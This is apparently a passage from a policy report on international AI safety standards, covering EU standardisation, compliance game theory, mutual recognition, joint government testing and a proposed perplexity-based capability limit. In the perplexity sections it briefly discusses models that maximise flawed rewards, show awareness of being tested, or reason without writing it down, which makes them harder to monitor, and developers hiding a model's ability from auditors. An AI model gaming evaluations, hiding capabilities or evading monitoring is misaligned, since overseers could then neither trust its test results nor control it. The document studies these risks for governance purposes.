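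The mismatch between standards and law is partly deliberate. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) reports that ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC guidelines stop drafters from addressing legal compliance, to keep standards from creating trade barriers. This helps companies use the same standard in Brazil and Japan, but following it may not satisfy the law in either country. In Europe, an annex links each harmonised standard to the Act, but there is no global AI law to which ISO could link its standards.

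The EU has only partly broken with the international texts. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) counts 15 published standards in the work programme of JTC 21, the European committee, including ISO/IEC texts that the committee adopted. The Joint Research Centre thought that international work on transparency could provide a solid foundation, and that some controls from existing security standards would apply to AI.

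Critics accuse the EU of protectionism. *Europe Goes Protectionist on Global Technical Standards* (2023), from the American technology think tank ITIF, argues that the EU wants to ignore international processes and trade law, and rejects the EU's claim that home-made standards promote European values. The charge is weak for risk management, where the EU had a specific reason to reject the existing definition of risk. It would be stronger if the EU replaced international texts that already met its needs, because Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to use the relevant parts of a standard even when they can't use all of it.

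A company may have to follow two standards. If Alder sells its hiring tool in Europe and Asia, an Asian customer may accept its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but Alder will need to follow EN 18286 to get the presumption of conformity in the EU.

### Two games between governments

Trade law leaves countries so much room to depart from a standard that whether they follow the same one depends largely on what they gain from it. Two simple games with invented payoffs illustrate how this gain varies with the kind of standard.

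In the first, two countries each choose between two formats for reporting AI incidents. If they choose the same one, each gains 3, because their officials can easily use each other's reports. If they choose different ones, both get 0. Once both use the first format, a country that switches to the second falls from 3 to 0, so neither needs inspections or fines to make it keep using the first. They may argue for years about whose format to adopt, but the agreement will hold once they reach it.

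In the second game, each country decides whether to make its developers follow a costly safety standard. The first number in each pair is country A's payoff.

| | B complies | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

As in Alder and Birch's safety test, each country gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. Both therefore defect and get 2 each, instead of the 3 each they would get if both cooperated.

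Now suppose that other countries detect a defection with probability *q* and impose a penalty *P*. A country whose partner complies will do so too if 3 is at least as much as 4 − *qP*, which means:

$$qP \geq 1$$

The condition is the same if the partner defects. With a 25% chance of detection, the penalty must be at least 4, a lone defector's entire payoff. With a 5% chance, it must be at least 20. The penalty can be the loss of cooperation instead of a fine. If a breach ends the cooperation and a country's payoff falls from 3 to 2 a year, the country loses 4 over four years.

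This assumes that the test never accuses an honest country. Let *f* be the probability that it does. Complying now also carries an expected penalty, *fP*, so the condition becomes:

$$(q-f)P \geq 1$$

If the test flags 25% of defectors but 15% of honest countries, the penalty must be at least 10 to deter cheating. An honest country would then expect to lose 1.5 to wrongful penalties, leaving it with 1.5, less than the 2 it would get with no agreement. Even with the smallest penalty that deters cheating, the agreement is worth joining only if the test is at least twice as likely to flag a defector as an honest country. If it is equally likely to flag either (*q* = *f*), no penalty is large enough to deter cheating.

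If countries don't accept a test, a government accused of breaking a standard can blame the choice of harness or questions, and its allies may reasonably hesitate to punish it. The lack of a trusted test for dangerous capabilities is therefore a problem for enforcement as well as engineering.

### Which game AI safety resembles

Much of the existing work on AI standards resembles the first game. Countries gain from sharing definitions, report formats and test descriptions, and none gains much by secretly using different ones. Safety rules could also fit this game if governments fear their own country's AI. Suppose a government expects that letting its developers skip the standard would cause an accident at home that lowers its payoff by 2. Defecting alone would then bring it 2 instead of 4, so it would rather comply and get 3.

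There are also good reasons to think the second game applies. Like a developer that slows down alone, a government that delays a powerful model makes sacrifices for safety that others share, and these can include military advantage. It may also doubt that it could detect a rival's breach, especially if the rival uses the model only internally. A country that expects a lasting lead also has less reason to fear the end of cooperation, because it may no longer need its partners by then.

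Whether countries are in a coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma seems to depend on what a standard requires. Agreeing on a common test report is mostly a coordination game. Agreeing to withhold any model that fails the test is a prisoner's dilemma, unless governments fear their own models enough. Countries could agree quickly on the report and never agree on the rule, so wide adoption of today's general standards is weak evidence that they would accept a limit that requires them to give something up.

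### Accepting another country's tests

Mutual recognition saves a company from repeating a test in every country where it sells, but trade law encourages it only weakly. Under Article 6.1, WTO members must accept foreign test results "whenever possible", provided they are satisfied that the other country's procedures give equivalent assurance. The importing country decides whether they do. Article 6.3 only encourages members to negotiate recognition agreements when another member asks.

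Such agreements can take a long time to work even where the technical rules are mature. The EU and the United States signed one in 1998 that was meant to cover inspections of medicine factories, but the American regulator did not finish assessing every EU country's inspectorate until 2019. Both sides already agreed broadly on how to run a clean factory, so most of the effort went into checking whether they could trust each other's inspectors.

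For AI, governments would also have to agree on how to test a model and how much access the tester needs. The AI Act lets foreign organisations test products only if their country has an agreement with the EU. Without one, a foreign maker of facial recognition systems that needs an outside assessment must go to an approved body in Europe, even if an equally competent laboratory at home has already examined the same product.

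Countries could start by accepting one another's measurements, such as a hiring tool's selection rates, and judging the results under their own laws. They would still need to trust the foreign laboratory that took the measurements and the method it used.

### What 24 countries have in place

The AI programme of the World Internet Conference also looked at standards and recognition in its November 2026 assessment of 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income countries and three poorer ones. Researchers searched public sources for evidence on 130 yes-or-no questions, grouped into 22 indicators, and placed each country in one of five tiers on each indicator. The two highest tiers count as "relatively stable arrangements".

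| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | about two-thirds |
| Mutual recognition, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement | under 30% |
| Sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders | under 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | about a quarter |

In a sample of 24 countries, these shares amount to about 16 for setting standards, at most seven for each of the two cross-border indicators and about six for incident reporting. This fits the two games fairly well, since countries readily write standards and join committees but do less of the work that would expose a breach.

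However, the criteria explain part of the gap. A country reaches the second tier on standards if it has published a national AI standard (which may be a copy of an international one), takes part in SC 42, and has one other arrangement, such as a plan for more standards. It doesn't have to show that any company follows the standards. The second tier on incident reporting is harder to reach, because it requires a legal duty, an official reporting channel and public records of real incidents.

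The recognition figure is also easy to misread, because the number of countries that would accept one another's AI test results could be well below seven. A country can reach the second tier without recognising any foreign certificate if it has joint investigations and rulings on foreign AI providers, together with a way to handle disputes or review foreign services. A country that belongs to an international arrangement for recognising accreditation, but does nothing else on the list, gets the lowest tier.

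The World Internet Conference acknowledges that countries publish different amounts of information and that a lack of evidence doesn't prove a country has no arrangement. It chose the countries partly because public information about them was available, so the shares don't describe the world as a whole. France, Germany and Italy all get credit for EU regulations, so one law can count three times. The report is more useful for showing where documented arrangements are thin than for measuring the size of the gaps.

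### Whether legal force decides compliance

In four established international systems, countries do not seem to follow binding standards clearly better than voluntary ones. This suggests that other factors matter at least as much as legal force.

| System | Legal status | Who checks | Likely cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet protocols | Voluntary | Nobody officially | The product doesn't connect |
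| Aviation standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Binding, but a country can notify differences | International auditors and other governments | Airlines lose routes |
| Nuclear safety standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Largely advisory | Visiting experts from other countries | Criticism, and perhaps public opposition |
| Basel banking rules | Not legally binding | Other supervisors, and investors | Banks lose trust and may pay more to borrow |

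The history of the internet offers a rough test of whether legal force makes a standard succeed. From 1990, the US government required federal agencies to buy equipment that supported ISO's network protocols. The Internet Engineering Task Force's rival protocols were voluntary, but they worked and people already used them. Anyone who ignored them was cut off from a growing network. The voluntary protocols won, and the government dropped its exclusive requirement in 1995.

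The same organisation has had much less success with a rule that mainly protects people other than those who follow it. In 2000 it recommended that network operators block traffic with forged sender addresses, which attackers use to overwhelm websites. An operator pays to filter its own traffic, but most of the benefit goes to other people's websites. Two decades later, many networks still did not filter. Standards for connecting AI agents could well spread as the protocols did, but safety tests for AI models are more like the filtering recommendation.

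Aviation has the strongest legal basis of the four. Countries that belong to ICAO must notify it if their rules differ from its standards. They must also recognise one another's airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences if the issuing country met the minimum standards. The notices are often incomplete, but the system has force because ICAO audits countries and each country controls which foreign airlines may use its airports. After ICAO auditors found serious weaknesses in Thailand's aviation authority in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating. ICAO lifted its warning in 2017, after Thailand reformed its regulator and re-examined its airlines.

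A government could similarly refuse to let an unsafe AI model onto its market, but this would be harder to enforce because a model can reach users over the internet or as a downloaded file, whereas a plane has to land. Aviation inspectors can also use decades of accident investigations to identify unsafe airlines, while AI inspectors have far less experience to draw on.

In nuclear safety, countries rely heavily on persuasion. IAEA standards are binding for the agency's own work and the projects it assists, but are otherwise mostly advisory. Countries that have joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety also report to one another and answer questions at regular meetings. Plant operators have a strong reason to help each other, because an accident in one country can close plants elsewhere. Germany shut several reactors within days of the Fukushima disaster in Japan in 2011.

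Fukushima also showed the limits of advice. An IAEA team visited Japan in 2007 and recommended that it clarify the role of its nuclear regulator. When the accident happened, the regulator still belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2015, countries considered a binding rule on the design of new plants but adopted a non-binding declaration instead. Like nuclear operators, AI developers want to avoid an accident that discredits their whole industry, so peer review could help them too. It would work less well for them because nuclear operators know more about good practice and compete less with one another.

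The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, has no legal power over any country. Yet more than 100 countries adopted its 1988 rule that internationally active banks hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. The United States and Britain had first agreed on a common approach, and other countries had reason to fear that their banks could lose access to New York and London. Investors could also compare the ratios, so banks that looked weak could face higher borrowing costs even though their country had broken no law.

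The measure was less uniform than it looked. In 2013, the committee asked banks to assess the same hypothetical loans and found that the banks' own risk models could move a reported ratio of 10% by as much as two percentage points either way. It later limited how far banks could rely on such models. Two financial centres could plausibly start something similar for AI, perhaps by requiring a common safety report from any developer that sells there. But AI has no agreed measure of danger comparable to the unit used for bank capital. Investors also lose money when a bank fails, whereas most of the damage from a misused model might fall on people who own no shares in its developer.

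All four systems survived long enough to become well known, so they are no guide to how often similar attempts fail. They still suggest that a treaty alone would not be enough. Exclusion from a network, an airport or a financial market hurts quickly, and the threat of it works when others can recognise a breach. The treaty behind ICAO helped by giving governments agreed grounds for action. A treaty limiting dangerous AI capabilities could do the same, but governments would still need a test they trusted to detect breaches.

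### The Brussels effect

A large market can sometimes spread its standards without any agreement between countries. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for companies following EU rules outside the EU because one set of procedures is cheaper than two. Roberts and Ziosi think it is unclear whether companies will do this with the European AI standards.

Whether a company applies European requirements worldwide probably depends on the requirement. Suppose an AI company would need $5 million a year to maintain a separate model for Europe, while training its only model to meet European requirements would add $3 million to its worldwide costs. It would apply the European requirements everywhere. But if the EU required only a warning label that the company could switch on by location for $50,000, customers elsewhere might never see it.

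The effect should therefore be strongest for choices made during training, such as which data a developer uses, because training a second large model is expensive. It should be weaker for filters, labels and human review, which a company can vary by country. This could help safety, since a model trained to be less likely to help with weapons would behave that way wherever people used it. But someone would first have to write a requirement that reliably produced such a model.

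A company can also avoid EU rules by keeping its products out of the EU market. In 2024, Meta withheld some of its models from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Companies have more reason to do this when compliance is expensive, and the EU cannot use market access as leverage over developers that never planned to sell there. The EU's influence is also weaker for now because the duties for high-risk systems have been postponed to December 2027, so companies can still sell those systems in Europe without meeting them.

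Where the Brussels effect does work, countries outside the EU end up with a de facto standard that their experts had little part in writing. They may follow it for trade, but they are less likely to defend it when it becomes inconvenient.

### Forum shopping

Companies and governments can also engage in forum shopping, which means taking a proposal, product or dispute to whichever organisation is likely to give the most favourable result. A developer might submit a draft standard to an industry consortium if it expects harder questions at ISO, or seek certification where auditors are lenient. Roberts and Ziosi warn that the growing number of organisations writing AI rules makes this easier.

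Consistent rules reduce the temptation to shop for a favorable regulator. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "regulatory interoperability" for intentional overlap between countries' rules, such as when several countries put the same standard into their laws. The paper lists its purposes as including reducing "regulatory venue shopping", making trade easier and lowering barriers for new companies.

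Mutual recognition can make forum shopping worse if it comes before common criteria. Imagine five countries that accept one another's certificates. Each country's testers wrongly pass an unsafe model 10% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and they don't tell one another about failures. A developer that tries all five has this chance of obtaining at least one certificate:

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$$

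The model could then enter all five markets, even though each country's testers would have stopped it nine times out of ten. In reality, testers would probably share some blind spots, so repeated attempts would help the developer less. But the developer would know which country was the most lenient and could try there first.

Some competition between organisations is useful while nobody knows which tests work best. A new institute may find a weakness that an older committee missed, and a single global test would give every developer the same target to train for. Competition becomes dangerous when developers can keep quiet about the tests they failed. The AI Act addresses this within Europe by requiring the bodies that assess high-risk systems to tell one another when they refuse, suspend or withdraw a certificate. Countries that recognised each other's tests would need a similar rule and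 have to persuade developers and security agencies to let details of failed models cross borders.

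## What the gaps mean for international agreement on AI safety

Some agreements on AI safety depend much less on technical standards than others. Two governments that promise to warn each other about dangerous incidents mainly have to agree on what counts as an incident. If they promise to withhold dangerous models, each needs a way to check that the other is doing so.

### Four uses of standards in an agreement

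Suppose Alder's government is negotiating with a foreign one. They might want standards for any of four purposes:

| Use | Example | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | Both count it as an incident when an agent breaks out of a test and an engineer stops it in time | Lag: committees often define a term years after people need it |
| Comparable test results | Both test Alder-2 and can tell whether a difference comes from the model or the test | Content and lag: no published standard fixes the harness and settings, and ISO/IEC 42119-8 is unfinished |
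| Acceptance of each other's checks | The foreign government lets Alder sell Alder-2 because Alder's government has tested it | Binding: countries rarely have to accept a foreign result |
| Proof that a limit is kept | Alder's government shows that none of its developers has exceeded an agreed level of capability | All three, starting with content: there is no trusted test for the level |

A faster committee would solve most of the problem with terms and part of the problem with test results. It would help much less with acceptance, because the foreign government could agree with every line of the test standard and still distrust the laboratory. Proof is even harder, because even with a good test, the foreign government would need to know about models that Alder uses only internally, and a standard can't give it access to them.

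### A limit based on perplexity

In late 2026, two American developers argued in public about how to measure such a limit. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a shared metric for safety standards. Developers would agree not to cross certain limits until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made the broader case for limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

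To calculate perplexity, a tester splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and records the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it. Suppose the text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The perplexity is then:

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{4}\times\tfrac{1}{8}\times\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{-1/4} = 256^{1/4} = 4$$

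A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave a probability of 1/2 to each token that actually came next would score 2. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. Lower is better for both, so developers agreeing to limit capability would promise not to train a model that scored below a set minimum.

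The measure is attractive because it sums up a broad range of abilities in one number and doesn't max out as easily as an ordinary benchmark. Developers can also apply it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and so get a warning before reinforcement learning (RL), the stage in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards.

But the scores are hard to compare between companies. If another model gives the same passage the same total probability, 1/256, but splits it into eight tokens, its perplexity is only 2, although it predicts the passage no better. Testers can correct for this by dividing the passage's log probability by the number of characters instead of tokens.

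The text used to measure loss matters too. OpenAI measured its models on a held-out part of its own codebase, where GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had a loss of 0.237 on Anthropic's measure. Yet the two models are only three points apart (176.4 and 179.4) on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index of many capability benchmarks. A common limit of 0.5 would therefore be meaningless until both companies used the same text.

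Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, expect that a neutral organisation could build a shared dataset fairly easily. The organisation would probably have to keep the text secret, because a developer that had it could train a model to predict it badly. Developers normally want their models to score well on benchmarks, but a powerful model would have to score badly to stay within this limit.

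### Anthropic's three objections

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

One drawback is that loss doesn't register what models learn from RL. OpenAI's older models are a good example:

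| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A minimum loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Similarly, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, although they came out almost three years apart (thezvi, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

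In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much developers could still improve their models under a fixed limit, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the perplexity of their pretrained versions and fitted a line that predicts a capability score from perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. A gain of 20 points would take about 35 months at the slower rate instead of 18.

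The result may not carry over to the leading closed models, as Ivanov says. A real limit would also give developers a reason to put more effort into RL, which could make the slower rate faster. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for RL alone to produce an AI that surpasses the best human researchers. So Kaplan's objection is correct, and a perplexity limit would be incomplete. It could still be useful, since halving the speed of progress would be a large effect.

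The second drawback is that the measure is easy to game. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives zero probability to any token containing it, so its perplexity on any text with a Z is infinite, however capable the model is. An inspector would notice that trick, but developers have subtler options, such as changing how they end a training run or training the model on something other than predicting the next token. These would do little commercial harm, because customers don't pay for low loss. A developer would have to make its product worse or lie to get a worse score on a broad set of capability tests.

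Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to bring out any ability the developer hid. This should catch crude cheating. It may still be unclear whether a new training method counts as cheating, so someone would need the authority to decide.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller pretrained models with much more reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. Heavy training on a flawed reward can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing what its developers wanted. As evidence, Kaplan cites four Claude models that went through the later stages of training at about the same time. In automated tests, misaligned behaviour fell as the models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

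That is weak support for the claim, because there are only four models and Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested. The comparison also uses pretrained models of different strength rather than different amounts of RL on the same model. OpenAI has the opposite worry, which Kaplan accepts is real, that better pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Nobody has yet shown which danger is greater.

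机器之心 reports that Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The combination would be harder to game, but negotiators could dispute several numbers instead of one.

### From a yardstick to an agreement

OpenAI's proposal leaves out most of what a treaty would need. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

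A limit on pretraining loss would be hard to set because the pace of improvement keeps changing. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If negotiators set the limit 0.02 below the loss of the best current model, developers would reach it in about eleven months at the old pace. At the new pace they would reach it in under seven weeks, while a standards committee was still voting on whether to start the project.

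A limit would also leave developers free to discover better training methods that they weren't allowed to use. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang. If the agreement collapsed, or a spy stole the methods, someone could catch up very quickly. Countries would therefore have more to gain from breaking the agreement and less time to respond to a breach. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would do more good than harm, partly because it would delay dangerous models and developers could add to it later. They would prefer a limit that also restricted research on pretraining methods.

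Checking would be easiest when developers publish their pretrained models. Ivanov measured 19 such models without needing anyone's permission. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so American officials could check some Chinese models at home. They couldn't check unpublished models this way, and Chinese officials would have the same difficulty with most American models.

### What governments have tested together

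Governments have meanwhile been working to make test results comparable. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, set up in November 2024, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. The network's members have run three joint testing exercises.

The first was a pilot in November 2024. American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on several languages and on whether it invented facts when summarising a text. They learned that small differences in set-up could change the scores, even for the same model.

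Singapore, Japan and the UK led the next exercise, on whether a model's safety depends on the user's language. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes introduced the project in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (February 2025). Testers translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round a model's safeguards.

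The models' safeguards varied in strength across languages and kinds of harm. The testers used another language model to grade the answers, and comparing its grades with human ones showed that its reliability varied too. This matters for any agreement, because a government that relied on the scores could penalise a developer for the testers' mistake. If a model seems to give twice as many harmful answers in Telugu as in English, for example, the difference might come from a grader that is poor at Telugu.

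The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists every member of the network as a participant except the United States, which is home to most of the leading developers. The testers mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests in different countries, so they treated the models' scores as secondary.

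This work is useful, and its modest aims suit the state of the science. But all three exercises were about method, and none obliged a government to accept another's result. Participants could also download most of the models or use them as ordinary customers. An agreement about the most dangerous capabilities would need tests of unreleased models, and developers and governments may want to keep the details secret.

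### What the network has agreed

The network met in San Diego in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the UK had become its coordinator. Dropping "safety" from the name may have made it easier to keep the United States in the group. It also means the members have promised less, since a country can measure a danger well without acting on it.

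In February 2026, the network published its areas of agreement on automated evaluations. MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) lists principles on objectives, transparency and reproducibility. The members had not settled how to extend evaluation from models to whole AI systems, or what information evaluators should share. These open questions are at least as important as the agreed principles, because most of the difficulty in testing an agent comes from the system around the model, and two countries can't compare results if they disagree about which details to disclose.

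NIST (2026) cautiously called this outcome a "preliminary consensus" and said that CAISI, its AI centre, would continue to advocate for US interests in the network. The network's members are national agencies rather than neutral experts, and every government advocates for its own interests.

The members then wrote a longer document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which gives best practice for such tests, including how to define what an evaluation is for and how to choose one. It came out in July, seven months after the San Diego meeting. ISO/IEC 42001 took several times as long, but the comparison is uneven because ten members can agree more easily than several dozen, and nobody has to follow the network's document.

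Some members have also published advice on the unsettled points. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's ISED, recommends that evaluators report enough for others to understand a result, trust it and use it responsibly. A common reporting form based on this advice would give members most of what they need to compare results, even without an agreed pass mark.

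### The UN and Shanghai bodies

Two other groups of institutions include countries that the network leaves out.

| Body | Who takes part | Who or what is absent | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU | China and India | Test methods and joint tests |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts, serving as individuals | Governments as members, and military AI as a subject | Summaries of the evidence |
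| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all UN members | Any power to make rules | Discussion |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding countries | The United States and most other UN members | Too early to tell |

The UN General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025, and planned the first dialogue meeting for Geneva in July 2026. The panel's reports are meant to inform policy but not recommend it. The panel could still help with standards by stating which test methods good evidence supports. A government that distrusts the network might accept that judgement from a panel with experts from its own region. However, the United States voted against the list of panel members in February 2026, so it may not give the panel's conclusions much weight.

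China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, with Shanghai as its base, and 29 countries founded it in July 2026. The organisation gives countries outside the network another place to work on common rules. But if it develops its own tests, developers may face different test methods in Shanghai and in the network, and each side will be able to dismiss the other's results.

An agreement would most need to include the United States and China, which have the most advanced developers, but the only body in the table open to both governments has no power to make rules. Constantin reports that Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. Both governments have permanent seats on the council, but it is not equipped to write a test.

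### Does an agreement need mature standards?

The pessimistic argument has three premises:

1. An agreement works only if each country can tell whether the others are keeping it.
2. For AI safety, countries can tell only by using technical standards.
3. Standards for AI safety are not mature enough for this.

If all three premises are true, no effective agreement is possible yet. The premise about maturity is the best supported, at least for tests of dangerous capabilities and loss of control. It is false for basic terms and increasingly doubtful for simple automated tests.

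Countries must be able to check one another when a promise is tempting to break, such as a limit on AI capability. Checking matters much less for promises that mostly help whoever keeps them, such as using a common format for incident reports.

Three kinds of agreement could begin without a mature safety test, so countries may not always need technical standards to check one another.

Countries can promise to warn one another before they know how to measure the danger precisely. Under the International Health Regulations, a government that detects an outbreak answers four questions: whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether other countries could restrict travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours. Officials don't need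 a laboratory threshold to answer these questions, and negotiators could write similar ones for an AI agent that has escaped its operator's control.

Under the health rules, a country can also suffer for reporting promptly, and AI rules would share this weakness. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus promptly in November 2021, and other countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. A government that expects to lose trade or prestige by reporting an AI incident will be tempted to wait. An agreement could reduce the temptation by promising technical help to the country that reports, or by limiting how other countries may react.

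Mengesha proposes a registry in which companies and governments record in advance what they would do in particular emergencies. For the theft of a powerful model's weights, Alder might file a plan to tell its cloud providers within an hour, and its government might file one to alert other countries by the end of the day. The registry's staff would compare the plans and look for gaps, such as two organisations that each expect the other to make the first call. They could do this even if the participants disagreed about how likely the theft was.

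Companies might file vague plans or ignore them in a crisis. Mengesha suggests standard forms, and bonds that a company would lose if it failed to act as promised. Collecting the bonds would require a strong authority, which is easier to imagine within a country than between rival countries. Attackers could also use the plans to find weak defences, so the registry would have to keep parts of them confidential. Even so, an imperfect set of plans seems better than officials having to work out whom to contact during an emergency.

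**Countable quantities.** The computing power used to train a model is much easier to measure than its safety. If a data centre has 30,000 chips and each performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, the total after 100 days (8.64 million seconds) is:

$$30{,}000 \times 4\times10^{14} \times 8.64\times10^{6} \approx 10^{26}$$

That is California's threshold for a frontier model. An inspector who knew the number and type of chips could work out the most computing power a developer might have used, without seeing the model. Rival countries would still argue about access to data centres, and a developer could split the work between several sites, but everyone would understand the quantity being measured.

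Computing power has become a worse guide to danger. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws based on the scale of pretraining would lose force as developers found other ways to improve their models. By December 2026 this had happened to a surprising degree. Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Better algorithms had compensated for the lower computing power. The company has been asking legislators since June to lower the threshold to 10<sup>25</sup>.

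A lower computing threshold would help for a while, but it would also cover more developers whose models are not dangerous, and better algorithms would eventually make it possible to train dangerous models below it. Computing power is therefore a good way to decide which developers have to notify others or accept closer scrutiny, but it is much less suitable as the limit itself.

The gaps in technical standards prevent an agreement that limits what a model may be able to do, but they don't prevent every agreement on AI safety. Countries could start with notification and incident sharing now, and use computing power to decide who must take part.

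### Which should come first?

An optimist could argue that countries should agree on a limit before a trusted test of dangerous capabilities exists. Standards bodies and laboratories have little reason to develop such a test while no government will act on the result. On this view, once countries agree on a limit, the demand for a test will bring in the money, experts and access that are now missing.

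In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, before they had agreed on a way to measure yield from a distance. American scientists estimated it from seismic waves, but the rock under the main Soviet test site carried the waves better than the rock in Nevada did, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an American one of the same size. For years the US government accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, while many seismologists thought the method was at fault.

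In 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. The governments then agreed on how to verify the limit, and the treaty came into force in 1990. As the optimist would predict, the agreement had created a demand for better measurement, and both countries had said in 1976 that they would respect the limit in the meantime. But the verified treaty came 16 years after the signature, and poor measurements added to the distrust during those years.

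AI negotiators would be in a worse position than the scientists of 1974 in at least one respect, because a model's ability to help with a biological weapon has no unit comparable to the kiloton. Those scientists disagreed about how to measure a nuclear test's yield, but they all understood the unit. The EU's AI Act is a more recent warning, since its legislators created plenty of demand for standards and still had to postpone the law.

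Waiting for finished standards is also risky, because committees would have to guess what an agreement needed and the most dangerous models might arrive first. It is probably sensible to develop the agreement and the standards together, in stages. Governments could sign an agreement that requires notification and joint testing from the start and names the measurements they intend to develop. They would add a limit once testers from both sides could examine the same model and get the same answer. This would create some demand for a test without making the agreement depend on one that doesn't exist yet.

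### Whether AI safety institutes should write the standards

AI safety institutes are obvious candidates to develop those measurements. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* gives three reasons: they have technical experts inside government, are already active internationally, and can bring together the AI community in their own countries. Unlike ISO and IEC, they don't need income from selling documents, so they can publish their standards for free.

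The paper compares three groups in which the institutes could work. A group of countries that signed the Seoul Declaration on AI in 2024, mostly American allies, would be quick and expert but have little legitimacy elsewhere. The paper describes it as the best place to set safety thresholds. A group that also included China would be somewhat slower and more legitimate, and could write plans for responding to incidents. A group as broad as ISO/IEC's AI committee would have the most legitimacy but would be slow and less expert. The paper suggests using it for subjects that benefit from wide participation, such as standards for connecting systems.

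This division makes sense for trade and for rules among allies. It works less well for a limit that rivals have to keep, because China would have had no part in setting the threshold and could reasonably treat it as an American one. The United States and China would have to agree on such a threshold, even if that takes a long time.

Another objection to giving institutes the job is that they often rely on developers' goodwill for early access to models, which may make them reluctant to write tests those developers would fail. An institute that writes a test, runs it and advises its government on the result also has nobody to catch its mistakes. And its priorities can change with the government. The American institute, for example, began as the US AI Safety Institute but has since dropped "safety" from its name.

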